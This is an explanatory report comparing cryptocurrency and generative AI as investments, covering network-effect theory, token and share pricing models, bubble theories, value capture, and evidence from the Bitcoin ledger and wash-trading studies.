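# Cryptocurrency and Generative AI: Stand-Alone Usefulness and Investor Behaviour

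## What stand-alone usefulness means and how the two technologies differ

Cryptocurrency and generative artificial intelligence (AI) each drew hundreds of billions of dollars from investors within a few years. Cryptocurrencies are units of value that people hold and trade over the internet without a bank. Generative AI is software that writes, draws and programs on request. Critics have called both bubbles, but they differ in stand-alone usefulness. A chatbot could help its owner draft a letter even if nobody else had one, whereas a bitcoin wallet is useful only if other people will accept or buy bitcoin. It is an open question whether this difference explains how investors treated the two technologies.

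### The technologies and their short histories

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, with no bank or registry in charge. The computers add new transactions in batches called blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who altered an old entry would change every later fingerprint, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. On the Bitcoin network, computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle for the right to add the next block, and the winner collects new bitcoins plus fees. Owners authorise payments with a secret number called a private key.

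A token is a tradable unit that exists as an entry on a blockchain. Bitcoin is the oldest and best known. Some tokens are used to pay for computing on a particular blockchain, as ether is on Ethereum, and some let holders vote on a project's software. Others, like dogecoin, began as jokes. A token's makers write the rules for what a holder can do with it, and often the holder can only transfer it to someone else.

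A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. In the standard design an issuer takes in a dollar, keeps it in bank deposits or government debt, and promises to buy the token back for a dollar. A few issuers tried to do without reserves. TerraUSD relied on an algorithm to hold its price, and in May 2022 it fell from $1 to almost nothing within days (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023, *Crypto shocks and retail losses*).

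Bitcoin started in January 2009, the work of one or more programmers who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto. In 2017 a wave of projects sold new tokens straight to the public, often to fund software that nobody had yet written. A larger boom came in 2021. Bitcoin, which had cost $250 in August 2015, reached $69,000 in November 2021, and then, by Cornelli and colleagues' figures, it lost around three quarters of its value in 2022, a year that also saw the trading platform FTX go bankrupt. Professional money left too. Crypto start-ups had attracted close to $50 billion over 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 they attracted less than $10 billion, according to the PitchBook data that Sloan (2024) cites in *Is AI the new crypto?*

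Prices still recovered, and Bitcoin set a record of $126,080 in October 2025, the starting point for Daodu's *$100 a Week Into Bitcoin Since Its $126,000 Record High* (2026). By 4 December 2026 it had fallen about 60% to $50,330, after investors became afraid that AI could help break the cryptography behind private keys, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026).

Generative AI has a shorter commercial history. The most relevant systems here are large language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions. A chatbot is a large language model that people use through a chat window. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the first to reach a mass public. According to CTV News, OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced later that year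 that it had passed one billion active users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users by September.

For most of that time, investors who wanted to invest in AI through the stock market had to buy shares in a chip maker or a large software company with many other lines of business. That changed on 8 January 2026, when the Chinese developer Zhipu AI listed in Hong Kong. It was the first large-language-model company to go public, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, and it ended its first day of trading worth about $7.4 billion. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, followed on 19 November with the largest share offering in history, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

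### Stand-alone utility and network value

Stand-alone utility is the benefit a user gets from a technology even if nobody else uses it and its price never rises. Network value is the part of the benefit that depends on how many others use it. Economists drew this distinction with telephones and computers in mind. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, divided what a buyer will pay into a basic amount, which varies from person to person, and an extra amount that grows with the number of other users the buyer expects. Each additional expected user adds less than the one before. Gandal (2002), in *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects*, calls the basic amount the "stand-alone benefit".

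A word processor would be useful even to someone who had the only copy in the world, because they could still write a diary with clean pages and easy corrections. It becomes more useful when colleagues can open the same files. A telephone is almost useless to its only subscriber, because nearly all its value comes from being able to reach other people. It becomes very valuable once they have telephones too.

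A banknote has even less stand-alone utility than a telephone. A telephone's owner enjoys the calls, whereas a banknote's owner gets nothing from it until somebody else takes it. Shopkeepers take banknotes because they expect their suppliers to take them. This is different from speculation, which means buying an asset mainly because one expects to resell it at a higher price. A shopkeeper who accepts a ten-pound note expects only to spend it as ten pounds. Money can therefore be useful without having stand-alone utility or involving a bet on its price.

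Network value has a weakness that stand-alone utility lacks, because it depends on what buyers believe. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers have to guess how big a network will become before they join it. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. With other expectations, the same products at the same costs can end up sharing the market. Gandal describes two incompatible systems for four-channel sound that record companies launched in the early 1970s. Customers worried about owning the losing one, and by the middle of the decade both had failed.

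A bitcoin sits close to the banknote on this scale. People do benefit from using bitcoins to send money across borders without a bank's permission, or to keep savings where a government cannot easily reach them, but both uses depend on someone else accepting the coin. Without other users, a bitcoin would be almost useless, except perhaps as a curiosity. Unlike a banknote, it has no central bank managing its supply to keep prices steady, so a holder who only wants to make a payment takes on a price risk that the user of a ten-pound note mostly avoids.

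A stablecoin, like a banknote, is also useful mainly because other people accept it. It resembles the credit card in Gandal's account, where the card is the hardware and the merchants who accept it are the software. But if every other user vanished, a holder could still return the coin to the issuer for a dollar, provided the reserves were there. This supports the coin's price independently of its stand-alone usefulness. TerraUSD, which holders could not redeem for dollars in this way, collapsed.

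A chatbot, like a word processor, is useful on its own. A single user can ask it to translate a contract, explain a diagnosis or find the fault in a spreadsheet, and the answer is no worse if there are no other users. But "even if nobody else uses it" has to refer only to the benefit, not to who pays for the supply, because nobody would build a frontier model for one customer. Other people's use can also raise or lower the chatbot's value to a user. A large user base attracts developers who connect the chatbot to other software, which is ordinary network value, but a freelance translator might well earn more if no rival had the tool.

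All this gives an ordering but not a measurement. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, long-standing critics of this branch of economics, complained that their colleagues had "improperly modeled, incorrectly supported and inappropriately applied" the idea of network externalities. According to Gandal, they argued that theory alone cannot establish whether such effects are large enough to matter. The warning is relevant to tokens because it is much easier to point out that bitcoin has network value than to say whether that value is one dollar a coin or fifty thousand.

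### User benefit, revenue and asset price

A technology can be very good for its users, moderately good for the companies that sell it and terrible for people who bought shares in those companies. It therefore helps to distinguish between the benefit to users, the makers' revenue and the price of whatever asset investors trade.

ChatGPT shows the gap between the first two. By OpenAI's count, it had a little over 50 million subscribers when it had more than 900 million weekly users, so roughly one user in eighteen paid for a subscription. The others presumably benefited too, since they kept using it, but little of that benefit appears as subscription income. Economists define consumer surplus as the difference between the most a user would pay and what the user does pay. Value capture is the share of the total benefit that makers and owners keep as profit, and it is not necessarily large.

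The link between revenue and asset price is even less certain. An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth for the income or services it will yield, excluding any gain from reselling it to someone willing to pay more. For a young company, nearly all of that income lies in the future. Shlomo Benartzi and Stefano Puntoni, two academics who study decision-making and marketing, give an example. If an AI company will generate $100 of value in five years, and investors discount the future at 10% a year, it is worth about $62 today. If it will instead generate $50 in ten years, and the discount rate is 20%, it is worth about $8. Benartzi and Puntoni consider both sets of assumptions plausible guesses. A bubble is a period in which an asset trades well above its fundamental value because buyers expect to resell it. With such a wide range of plausible values, it is hard to tell from the price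 alone whether a bubble is under way.

A coin is also hard to compare with an AI company because a token is generally not a share. A shareholder owns part of a business, with a legal claim on its profits and usually a vote. A bitcoin has no business behind it and pays no income. On 4 December 2026, the roughly 20 million existing bitcoins had a market value of about $1 trillion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had finished its first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). The totals are similar, but only Anthropic's is a guess, however wild, at future profits. A crypto exchange would be a closer counterpart to an AI company, because it is a business that collects fees whether its customers make or lose money.

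The difference also affects who can speculate. People have to acquire bitcoin to use it, so every user is also an owner with a stake in the price, whereas chatbot subscribers hold nothing they could resell. From early on, anyone with a phone could trade tokens at any hour, but the leading AI developers stayed private and the general public could rarely invest in them. For this reason, the start-up investor James Norman (2026) argued in *Don't Mistake AI Hype for a Bubble* that a fall in AI valuations would mostly hurt venture funds. He was writing in April 2026, seven months before Anthropic listed. Some of the difference in how people behaved may therefore come from what they were able to buy and have little to do with usefulness.

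### Three claims, and who believes them

The idea that usefulness explains the two booms breaks down into three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

1. When a technology has little stand-alone use, speculation is left to set the price of its assets.
2. When a technology has a lot of stand-alone use, the price of its assets stays near fundamental value.
3. Investors respond to measured use, meaning that they put in money when evidence of use improves and take it out when the evidence disappoints.

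The first claim can apply only where nothing else, such as a central bank or reserves, anchors the price, since banknotes and well-backed stablecoins hold their value with no stand-alone use. Evidence that payments or other network uses account for token prices would count against it. The second claim would fail if investors badly overpaid for something that worked. An obvious alternative to the third is that investors may mostly watch the price and buy whatever has been going up.

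Norman comes closest to the second claim. He argues that in a true bubble the technology fades away once speculation ends, and that AI will not, since it already writes code and answers customers' questions. He may be right that AI will last, but he uses "bubble" in a different sense from this report, which uses the word to describe prices. Norman also accepts that some AI companies will prove overvalued.

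Benartzi and Puntoni compare dogecoin, which rose more than 200-fold in early 2021 and then lost almost all of that gain, to the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s. They see AI as already useful, citing a survey of about 800 executives in which roughly three quarters reported gains, but they decline to say whether the market has priced it correctly. Cornelli and colleagues are harsher about crypto, criticising its "lack of productive real-world use cases". Sloan reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, drew a similar distinction in 2024, complaining that hype and "grifting" of the sort familiar from crypto had spilled over into AI and were clouding the science.

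Others also doubt the case for AI. Albert Edwards, a strategist at the bank Société Générale, said in 2024 that the promised surge in AI profits reminded him of the late 1990s. He was objecting to share prices, and the technology could still be useful. Richard Murphy, who writes the blog Tax Research UK, went much further in October 2025, arguing that greed drives crypto, whose value depends on finding new buyers, and that fear of being left behind drives spending on AI. His case against crypto is a blunter version of the first claim. His case against AI rests partly on the assertion that it cannot create anything new. BNN Bloomberg reported that Anthropic announced a discovery with long-term implications for cryptography in the week of bitcoin's December 2026 fall, which weakens that assertion. His separate point that the spending may not earn a return is stronger.

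Some investors back both technologies. Cathie Wood's fund company ARK Invest has published bullish forecasts for bitcoin and AI for years, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised large funds for each. The best argument for their position is that network value is as real as any other kind. A telephone is useful only because other people have one too, and if enough people come to treat bitcoin as money or as a store of savings, a high price can be justified. On that view, stand-alone usefulness is the wrong test for a currency, and the right one is how many people use tokens for something other than trading them.

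## Theory: how usefulness enters the price of an asset

Economists' models of networks and tokens give reasons to doubt that more use of a token reliably means a higher price. If it doesn't, counting users can't settle what the token is worth. Other models explain how investors can overpay for shares in a technology that works very well.

### Joining a network

Suppose a product costs each user 10 and brings a benefit of a + b·n, where a is the stand-alone utility, n is the share of the population that uses the product, and b = 40 is the extra benefit a user gets when everybody has it. A linear benefit keeps the arithmetic simple, but in Gandal's formula, later users may add less than earlier ones.

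If a is 0, the product is like a telephone. The first person to join would pay 10 and get nothing back, so nobody joins if people expect nobody else to. If they expect everybody to join, everybody does, because each pays 10 for a benefit of 40. Both outcomes are stable. If only enthusiasts making up 5% of the population joined, they would get 2 each and give up. If everybody had the product and a tenth of them left, the rest would still get 36 and stay. The tipping point is n = 0.25, where the benefit is exactly 10, so people join only if they expect more than a quarter of the population to join.

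If stand-alone utility, a, is 12, the product is like a word processor. Its first user has a net gain of 2 even if nobody else joins, so everyone joins regardless of what they expect others to do. A smaller a also helps. With a = 6, nobody would buy the product for its own sake, but the tipping point drops from 25% of the population to 10%.

Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, found that a communications service can typically end up with any of several different sets of subscribers at the same price. Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, worked out when such a service has a critical mass, a minimum size below which it cannot last.

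The all-or-nothing result depends on everybody being alike. Katz and Shapiro let people differ and assume that a few would pay more than the product costs even if nobody else used it. When all sellers' products work together, their model has only one possible outcome. Those few join first, which makes the product worthwhile for people who are slightly less keen, and so on. But the network keeps growing only if there are enough people at each level of keenness. If hobbyists make up 1% of the population and everyone else is as in the telephone example, the hobbyists add only 0.4 to everyone else's benefit, so nobody else joins.

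A new network usually also has to compete with an old one. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied a new technology that arrives when many people already use an incompatible one. Those who switch early suffer most from being cut off from other users, so people may stay with the old technology even when switching would benefit them as a group. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". The opposite can also happen, when newcomers rush to the new technology and strand the users of the old one.

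Lai's *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"* (2009) works through a version of this model in which benefits are linear, as they are here. New users will choose the new technology regardless of what they expect others to do only if its stand-alone advantage exceeds the value of the old network, including the people who have yet to join it. Bitcoin has almost no stand-alone utility to help it meet this condition against the dollar, although the condition is less strict because people can hold both. A chatbot can be useful to its first user even if nobody else switches.

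### Pricing a coin

In the telephone example the cost of joining was fixed at 10. To use a token, people have to buy some, and the price depends on how many others want it. *Equilibrium Bitcoin Pricing* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2022) models this with people who live for two periods. When young, they have an income and can put part of it into dollars or coins. When old, they sell their holdings to the next generation and spend the proceeds. Coins are better than dollars for some purposes, such as moving money out of a country whose banks are failing, but buying them carries a transaction cost, and hackers steal a few.

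If investors do not mind risk, the price of a coin today is

p(today) = 1/(1 + r) × E[ (1 − h) × (1 + θ)/(1 + φ) × p(tomorrow) ]

Here r is the interest rate, h is the fraction of coins that hackers steal, and φ is the cost of buying coins as a fraction of their price. θ is the benefit of using coins per dollar's worth held, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. A buyer starts from the price expected tomorrow, adds the benefit of use, subtracts theft and fees, and discounts the result for the wait.

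Suppose there are no thefts or fees, and both θ and r are 5%. The two cancel out, so today's price equals the price people expect tomorrow. A coin is worth $100 if people expect to sell it for $100, and $50,000 if they expect to sell it for $50,000. Usefulness affects how fast the price has to rise for people to be willing to hold coins, but it does not determine what the price should be.

The benefit of using a coin is θ, the benefit per dollar of the coin's value, multiplied by tomorrow's price. Biais and colleagues cite World Bank data putting the cost of sending money abroad at around 6%. A migrant who avoids that fee saves $6 by using a coin worth $100 and $3,000 by using one worth $50,000. The benefit per coin is 500 times larger in the second case, although the network is equally good in both. If coins are worth nothing, nobody can use them to send money home, however many they have.

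So a price of zero always satisfies the equation. If everyone expects coins to have no purchasing power or resale value tomorrow, nobody will pay for one today. This is the same outcome as the telephone with no subscribers, expressed as a price. In the model, the price may drop to zero in any period and stay there. The cause may be real, such as a software flaw, an attack or a ban. The December 2026 fears about bitcoin's cryptography would count as a real cause. But the price can also crash simply because people stop believing that others will accept the coin.

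Smaller changes in belief also move the price. In a version of the model where people dislike risk and care equally about the present and the future, all the coins together are worth half of young people's income multiplied by 1 − π(1 + 1/θ), where π is the probability of a crash. If θ is 10%, the coins are worth about 34% of that income when people put the risk of a crash at 3%, and about 12% when they put it at 7%. The price is roughly two thirds lower in the second case, although the coins are just as useful for payments. Biais and colleagues then let this belief vary from one period to the next and find that prices keep moving even without news about the coins' usefulness. Economists call the trigger for such a change a sunspot, an event that matters only because people react to it together.

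To estimate how much of bitcoin's price movement came from use, Biais and colleagues searched web archives and found 39 events that made bitcoins easier or harder to spend, such as Expedia accepting them for hotel bookings in June 2014, and 43 that made them easier or harder to trade. They added data on transaction fees, thefts and other losses, then fitted the model to 432 weekly returns between September 2010 and December 2018. The returns that the fitted model requires had a standard deviation of 3.9%, against 17.3% for actual returns. Squaring the ratio of the two shows that changes in use and cost explain 5.2% of the variance. If the model and the measures are right, the other 94.8% is noise unrelated to use.

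The 94.8% is a residual, so any event missing from the lists counts as noise, as Biais and colleagues point out. In the model, a more useful coin needs a smaller price rise to attract holders, so if bitcoin had jumped 20% on the Expedia announcement, the jump would also have counted as noise. To fit the data, the benefit of using bitcoin has to be about 8% a week from 2015 on. Biais and colleagues admit that this may be implausible. They compare it with the 6% fee for sending money abroad, but a migrant pays that fee once per transfer, and few holders can have sent all their coins abroad every week. The calibration is decent evidence that a simple index of use cannot account for bitcoin's swings, but much weaker evidence that speculation accounts for the rest.

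### When users expect the token to rise

*Tokenomics* (Cong, Li and Wang, 2020) studied tokens that people need for a particular service. For example, people use Filecoin to buy and sell data storage on a marketplace of the same name. In the model, each user chooses whether to join and how many tokens to hold. The benefit grows with the platform's quality and the number of other users.

Holding tokens has a cost, because the same money could have earned interest elsewhere. But if users expect the token to gain value, the gain offsets part of that cost. With interest at 5% and an expected gain of 3%, keeping $100 in tokens for a year costs a user $2 instead of $5. This links adoption and price in a loop:

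1. People expect the platform to improve and attract more users.
2. They therefore expect the token's price to rise.
3. The expected rise makes tokens cheaper to hold, so more people join now.
4. A larger user base makes the platform more useful to each member, which attracts still more people.

The price of a token in this model is

P = (N × S × A / M) × [ (1 − α)/(r − μ) ]^(1/α)

where N is the share of people on the platform, S measures how much business they have to do there, A is the platform's quality and M is the number of tokens. The expected rate of price growth is μ, so r − μ is the cost of holding tokens. The last symbol, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly additional tokens become less useful to the same user. If α is one half, then halving the holding cost from 5% to 2.5% quadruples the price before anyone new has joined.

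Cong and colleagues see this as an advantage of tokens. People deciding whether to join a network ignore the benefit they would bring to others, so too few join. Tokens let early users share in the growth they help create, and in the model a platform with its own token grows faster than one that uses ordinary money. This is probably the best economic case for issuing a token. It also makes use harder to separate from speculation, because a Filecoin customer who joins partly for the price gain is doing both.

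The loop can also run backwards. If people expect the token to lose value, holding it costs them that loss as well as the interest they forgo, and some users leave. Cong and colleagues find that tokens steady the number of users when a platform suffers a one-off setback, because the platform then has more room to grow and users expect a larger gain from holding the token. But a setback that also lowers expectations of future growth can drive users away faster than it would without a token.

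A platform token's price is more firmly anchored than bitcoin's in the model of Biais and colleagues because it depends on the quality of a service. Once everyone has joined the platform, a standard formula for growing income gives the token's value. But an empty platform is useless to its first user, so it remains possible that nobody joins.

A more serious problem is that people need to hold a token only briefly to make a payment. Cong and colleagues note that a bitcoin payment takes 10 to 11 minutes to confirm. Suppose a platform handles $1 billion of payments a year, spread evenly, and each payment ties up tokens for ten minutes. At any moment, users would need only about $19,000 worth of tokens. A platform can therefore be very useful for payments while its token is worth little. Payments can support a high price only if people keep tokens for much longer than the payments take, and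 many of those who do are presumably hoping for a gain.

### Why a share is different

A share that pays $5 a year for ever is worth $50 to an investor who wants a 10% return. If a panic halves the price to $25, the dividend is still $5, and a new buyer earns 20% a year without ever having to sell. That attracts buyers and limits the fall. When a bitcoin halves in price, each coin also gives its holder half the benefit. In Biais and colleagues' equation, the benefit per dollar invested is still θ, so the coin is no more of a bargain than before.

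A platform token is somewhere between the two. The storage people can buy with Filecoin does not get worse when the token's price falls. But people who expect further falls will hold fewer tokens, and fewer people will use the platform.

Biais and colleagues claim only that dividends are independent of the share price "in perfect markets". An AI developer that pays for its computers by selling shares is an exception. If its share price collapsed, it would have less to spend on the next model and might earn less later. The link is still weaker than it is for a coin, because a customer who pays for help with spreadsheets gets the same help whatever the company's shares cost.

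### Gold and national money

Supporters of bitcoin reply that it is the same kind of store of value as gold and national currencies. These also trade far above the value of their direct use, and hardly anyone expects them to go to zero.

Gold has some stand-alone usefulness. If every investor lost interest tomorrow, jewellers and electronics makers would still buy it, although probably for much less. Their demand puts a floor under gold's price, whereas bitcoin has almost no such floor. Above the floor, gold's price depends on a shared belief much as bitcoin's does. Gold's thousands of years of history give savers a reason to expect that other people will keep sharing that belief, and bitcoin could in principle build up the same kind of record.

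Taxes give national money a price floor that direct use does not. Biais and colleagues rely on a 1974 argument by the economist Ross Starr. As long as people need dollars to pay their taxes, they will want some dollars even if they expect every shop to refuse them, so the price of a dollar in goods cannot fall to zero. Bitcoin lacks this floor because no large government requires people to pay taxes in it.

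Taxes rule out a price of zero for a currency, but they do not stop it from losing nearly all its value, as Zimbabwe's did in the 2000s. A weak link between use and price is also not unique to bitcoin, since economists have had trouble explaining exchange rates between ordinary currencies. Biais and colleagues cite 1983 work by Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff, who found that money supply, interest rates and trade balances did not help to predict those rates.

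"Digital gold" that everyone saves and nobody spends has a different problem. If using the coin brings no benefit, its price has to rise at least at the interest rate to keep people holding it, and faster if it might crash. Unless incomes grow that fast too, the next generation eventually cannot afford the coins. Biais and colleagues conclude that bitcoin can have a positive price only if its benefits exceed its costs for somebody at some point. Price swings are also a problem for bitcoin, because in their model a coin attracts fewer savers when its return varies more around the same average.

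The reply refutes the view that an asset with no direct use must be worth nothing, but it does not help anyone decide what the price should be. This makes the word "bubble" hard to apply. Biais and colleagues count the benefits of using bitcoin as its fundamental value, and those benefits grow with the price. Bitcoin could therefore trade at $50,000 without being above its fundamental value, or at $1 without being below it.

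### Overpaying for something that works

The value of shares in a useful technology depends on future profits, which investors do not know. A bubble can therefore form even when everyone agrees that the technology works. Michael Harrison and David Kreps gave the classic explanation in 1978. It requires that investors disagree about those profits and cannot easily sell short, which means borrowing a share and selling it, hoping to buy it back for less.

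Suppose two groups of investors, the trend followers and the sceptics, are waiting for an AI company's sales report. Both groups think good and bad news are equally likely, but they would interpret the news differently.

| | After good news | After bad news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the trend followers | $80 | $20 | $50 |
| Worth to the sceptics | $60 | $40 | $50 |
| Worth to whichever group is keener | $80 | $40 | $60 |

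Today, everyone thinks the share is worth $50 to someone who keeps it for good. But its owner can sell to the trend followers after good news and to the sceptics after bad news, so people will pay $60 for it (ignoring interest). The extra $10 is a bubble in the sense used here, because buyers pay it only for the chance to resell. Without short selling, the less keen group can only stay out of the market. If its members could sell borrowed shares, they would push the price back towards their own estimate.

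José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong developed this idea in 2003. In their model, investors disagree because they are overconfident about different pieces of information. More disagreement makes the right to resell more valuable, so bubbles come with heavy trading and large price swings. The argument also applies to useful products. A transformative technology may even be more prone to bubbles, since people can honestly disagree widely about its value.

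*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) found that share prices can rise and crash even if investors make no mistakes. At first, few companies use a new technology and nobody knows how productive it is. A diversified investor loses little if it fails, so investors do not demand much extra return for the risk, and good news raises the price. But as wide adoption becomes more likely, the whole economy comes to depend on the technology. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by diversifying, so they demand a higher return, and the price falls.

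The fall can be large even if the business is doing well. A company that earns $5 a share every year is worth $100 a share at a required return of 5%. If the required return rises to 8% while earnings grow to $6, the share is worth $75. Someone who bought at the top has lost a quarter of their money, although they paid no more than fundamental value at the time. Pástor and Veronesi, in a 2007 draft, called such bubbles "observable ex post but unpredictable ex ante". People looking back know which technologies succeeded, but investors at the time did not know which ones would. When Cong and colleagues added a similar change in risk to their model, the token's price also rose and then fell.

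### Who keeps the value

Investors may also judge a technology's benefits correctly and still overpay, because they overestimate how much of the benefit companies will keep. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming captured only a "minuscule fraction" of the social returns from new technology between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a blog post on the paper, gives the innovators' share as 2.2%.

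If generative AI produced $1 trillion of benefits a year and its makers kept 2.2%, they would earn $22 billion. An investor who assumed they would keep 10% would expect $100 billion and might pay about four and a half times what the actual earnings justified, despite estimating the benefits correctly. But 2.2% is an average over half a century and most of the economy, and a company with strong patents or customers who cannot easily leave might keep far more.

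In a 2005 revision, Nordhaus blamed the 1990s bubble in internet and technology shares on the "alchemist fallacy". An alchemist who learns to make gold cheaply expects to become rich at today's gold price, but once others copy the recipe, the price falls and the public gets most of the benefit. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER summary of the research, suggests only that part of the bubble might have come from investors overestimating how much of the benefit innovators could keep.

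Competition is the main reason value capture is often low. Suppose that, in Katz and Shapiro's model without network effects, the keenest customer would pay $10 more than the product costs to make. A single seller would charge $5 above cost, giving a profit of $25 and a consumer surplus of $12.50. With ten sellers of the same product, the price falls to about $0.91 above cost, consumer surplus rises to about $41, and the sellers share a profit of about $8. More people have the product, but the sellers' share of the total benefit has fallen from two thirds to one sixth. The calculation leaves out the fixed cost of developing the product. Where that cost is very high, as it is for frontier AI models, the market may never have ten sellers.

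Stand-alone usefulness can make it harder for a seller to profit from the value it provides. A user who gets the full benefit alone can switch to a rival without persuading anyone else to move. Network value ties customers to a seller, which may explain Katz and Shapiro's finding that companies with large networks tend to oppose making their products compatible with competitors' products. A chatbot company could therefore be much more useful to its customers than a social network is to its members and still be the worse investment.

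Shareholders do not necessarily receive all the gains that don't go to customers. *Winners and Losers* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2013) models an economy in which some of the gains go to the people who have the ideas. Those people cannot sell claims on their future ideas, so outside investors cannot buy a share of those gains. If a few researchers are essential to an AI company, they may receive as pay what its shareholders expected as profit.

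### What each model predicts

Of the three claims about usefulness and the two booms, theory gives the least support to the claim that very useful technologies keep their assets near fundamental value. Disagreement among investors and weak value capture can each move prices away from fundamental value without making the product less useful. Theory gives more support to the claim that speculation sets the price where stand-alone use is lacking. However, the models do not determine a single price in that case, and shared beliefs can set it even among people who intend only to spend their coins.

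A boom followed by a crash would fit most of these models, so researchers cannot tell them apart from a price chart alone. They also have to look at other evidence from the time, such as the number of users, trading volume and profits. Dates when betting against an asset became easier are especially useful, because prices should have weakened then if disagreement was holding them up. Bitcoin futures, contracts that let pessimists bet on a fall, began trading on the Chicago exchange CBOE on 10 December 2017. Investors could not sell shares in Zhipu AI or Anthropic short on a stock exchange until those companies listed in 2026.

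| Model | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a network (Katz and Shapiro; Farrell and Saloner) | Products with little stand-alone utility spread widely or die out. Products with a lot of it spread even among people who expect few other users. | A telephone-like product that keeps a small, steady share of a population whose members all have similar needs |
| Coins and beliefs (Biais and colleagues) | Prices often move sharply without news about use or safety. | Good measures of payments and transfers that explain most price movements |
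| Platform tokens (Cong and colleagues) | Prices rise with the number of users and with expectations of more. Some users leave when they stop expecting the price to rise. | Token prices that climb for years while use and expected use stay flat |
| Disagreement (Harrison and Kreps; Scheinkman and Xiong) | High prices come with heavy trading, and fall when short selling becomes easier. | Overpriced shares that hardly anyone trades, or that pessimists can easily sell short |
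| Learning and risk (Pástor and Veronesi) | Shares fall as wide adoption becomes likely, even if profits are growing, and move more closely with the whole market. | A crash with no change in how closely the shares follow the market |
| Weak value capture (Nordhaus) | Benefits to users grow much faster than profits, and share prices fall when investors notice. | Companies that keep high profit margins after many rivals offer the same product |

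## What blockchains are used for: ledger records and household surveys

If tokens are worth money because they are useful in a network, people should be using them for something other than trading. Anyone can download Bitcoin's full transfer history, but this use is hard to check there because the entries don't include names or reasons, and most of them are not payments. Surveys provide some of the missing information by asking people directly.

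### Reading a public ledger

An entry on the Bitcoin ledger lists the sending and receiving addresses, the amounts and the time. An address works like an account number, except that anyone can create as many as they like for free. By June 2021 the ledger contained 652 million transactions and 896 million addresses, according to *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021).

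Makarov and Schoar began by grouping addresses that seemed to have the same owner. When several addresses pay into one transaction, one person or company normally has the private keys to all of them. This rule fails when strangers pool their payments to confuse observers, so the software they used tries to skip such transactions. The rule also can't link the addresses of people who are careful never to use two of them together.

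Makarov and Schoar then removed transfers that owners make to themselves. Bitcoin's design creates many of these, because an address can only pass on whole amounts that it has received. Someone who received 10 bitcoins in one payment and wants to spend 8 has to send all 10 and take 2 back as change. Often the change goes to a new address. The next payment is made from that address, and its change goes to another new one, until the money runs out. Hackers use these "peeling chains" to make their funds harder to trace, but large exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken use them too. The researchers traced each chain back to its original owner. Only 10% of the volume on the ledger was transfers between different owners.

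To identify the owners, they used public websites and a commercial anti-money-laundering database, which gave them the addresses of 1,043 entities, including 393 exchanges. They classified the largest unnamed owners by behaviour. A typical exchange sends 53% of its outgoing bitcoins to other exchanges, whereas a typical gambling site sends 21% to exchanges. An unnamed owner was therefore probably an exchange or a trading desk if it mostly dealt with exchanges or regularly received coins from miners (the owners of the computers that add new blocks).

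About 80% of the remaining volume involved exchanges or probable trading desks. Illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3%. Makarov and Schoar conclude that most bitcoin transactions are linked to speculation.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. If a nurse in London buys bitcoin on an exchange and sends it to her brother in Lagos, who sells it for naira, all of that volume involves exchanges, but it is a family remittance. The 80% measures how much volume passes through exchanges, and some unknown part of it is payment. Still, much of it is transfers between exchanges, and Makarov and Schoar have a good explanation for these, which is that traders move bitcoin to profit from price differences between exchanges.

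Transfer volume is also a poor measure of saving, because someone who buys bitcoin and keeps it for ten years barely adds to it. If bitcoin is digital gold, a small number of people own most of what individuals hold directly. Makarov and Schoar estimate that individual investors directly held 8.5 million bitcoins at the end of 2020, and that the 10,000 largest of these investors owned around 5 million.

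### Fake trades

Most cryptocurrency trades are not recorded on a blockchain. Exchanges record them in their own books, and coins move on the ledger only when customers deposit or withdraw them. Bitcoin trading volume on exchanges appears to be at least ten times the volume on the ledger, according to *Decrypting New Age International Capital Flows* (Graf von Luckner, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2023). Outsiders have to rely on the exchanges' own figures, which exchanges have an incentive to inflate because looking busy attracts customers. One way to inflate them is wash trading, in which the same person is both buyer and seller.

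In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of faked trades in trade sizes. In many natural sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Real traders also like round numbers, and very large trades become rarer at a predictable rate. Faked trades tend to break these patterns. The researchers estimated that, on average, over 70% of the volume unregulated exchanges reported was fake. Regulated exchanges handled less than 1% of transactions in 2019, too few to make up for this.

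These tests are indirect, and an honest exchange with unusual customers could fail them. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) found trade sizes of little use for studying decentralised exchanges, where people trade through software on a blockchain. Those trades are public, so the researchers could look for wash trading account by account.

Fake trades may also affect prices. Gandal, Hamrick and colleagues studied Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange that collapsed in 2014. Prices rose on about 80% of the days with suspicious trading and about 55% of other days. The suspicious trades may have pushed the price up, or whoever made them may have traded more when it was already rising.

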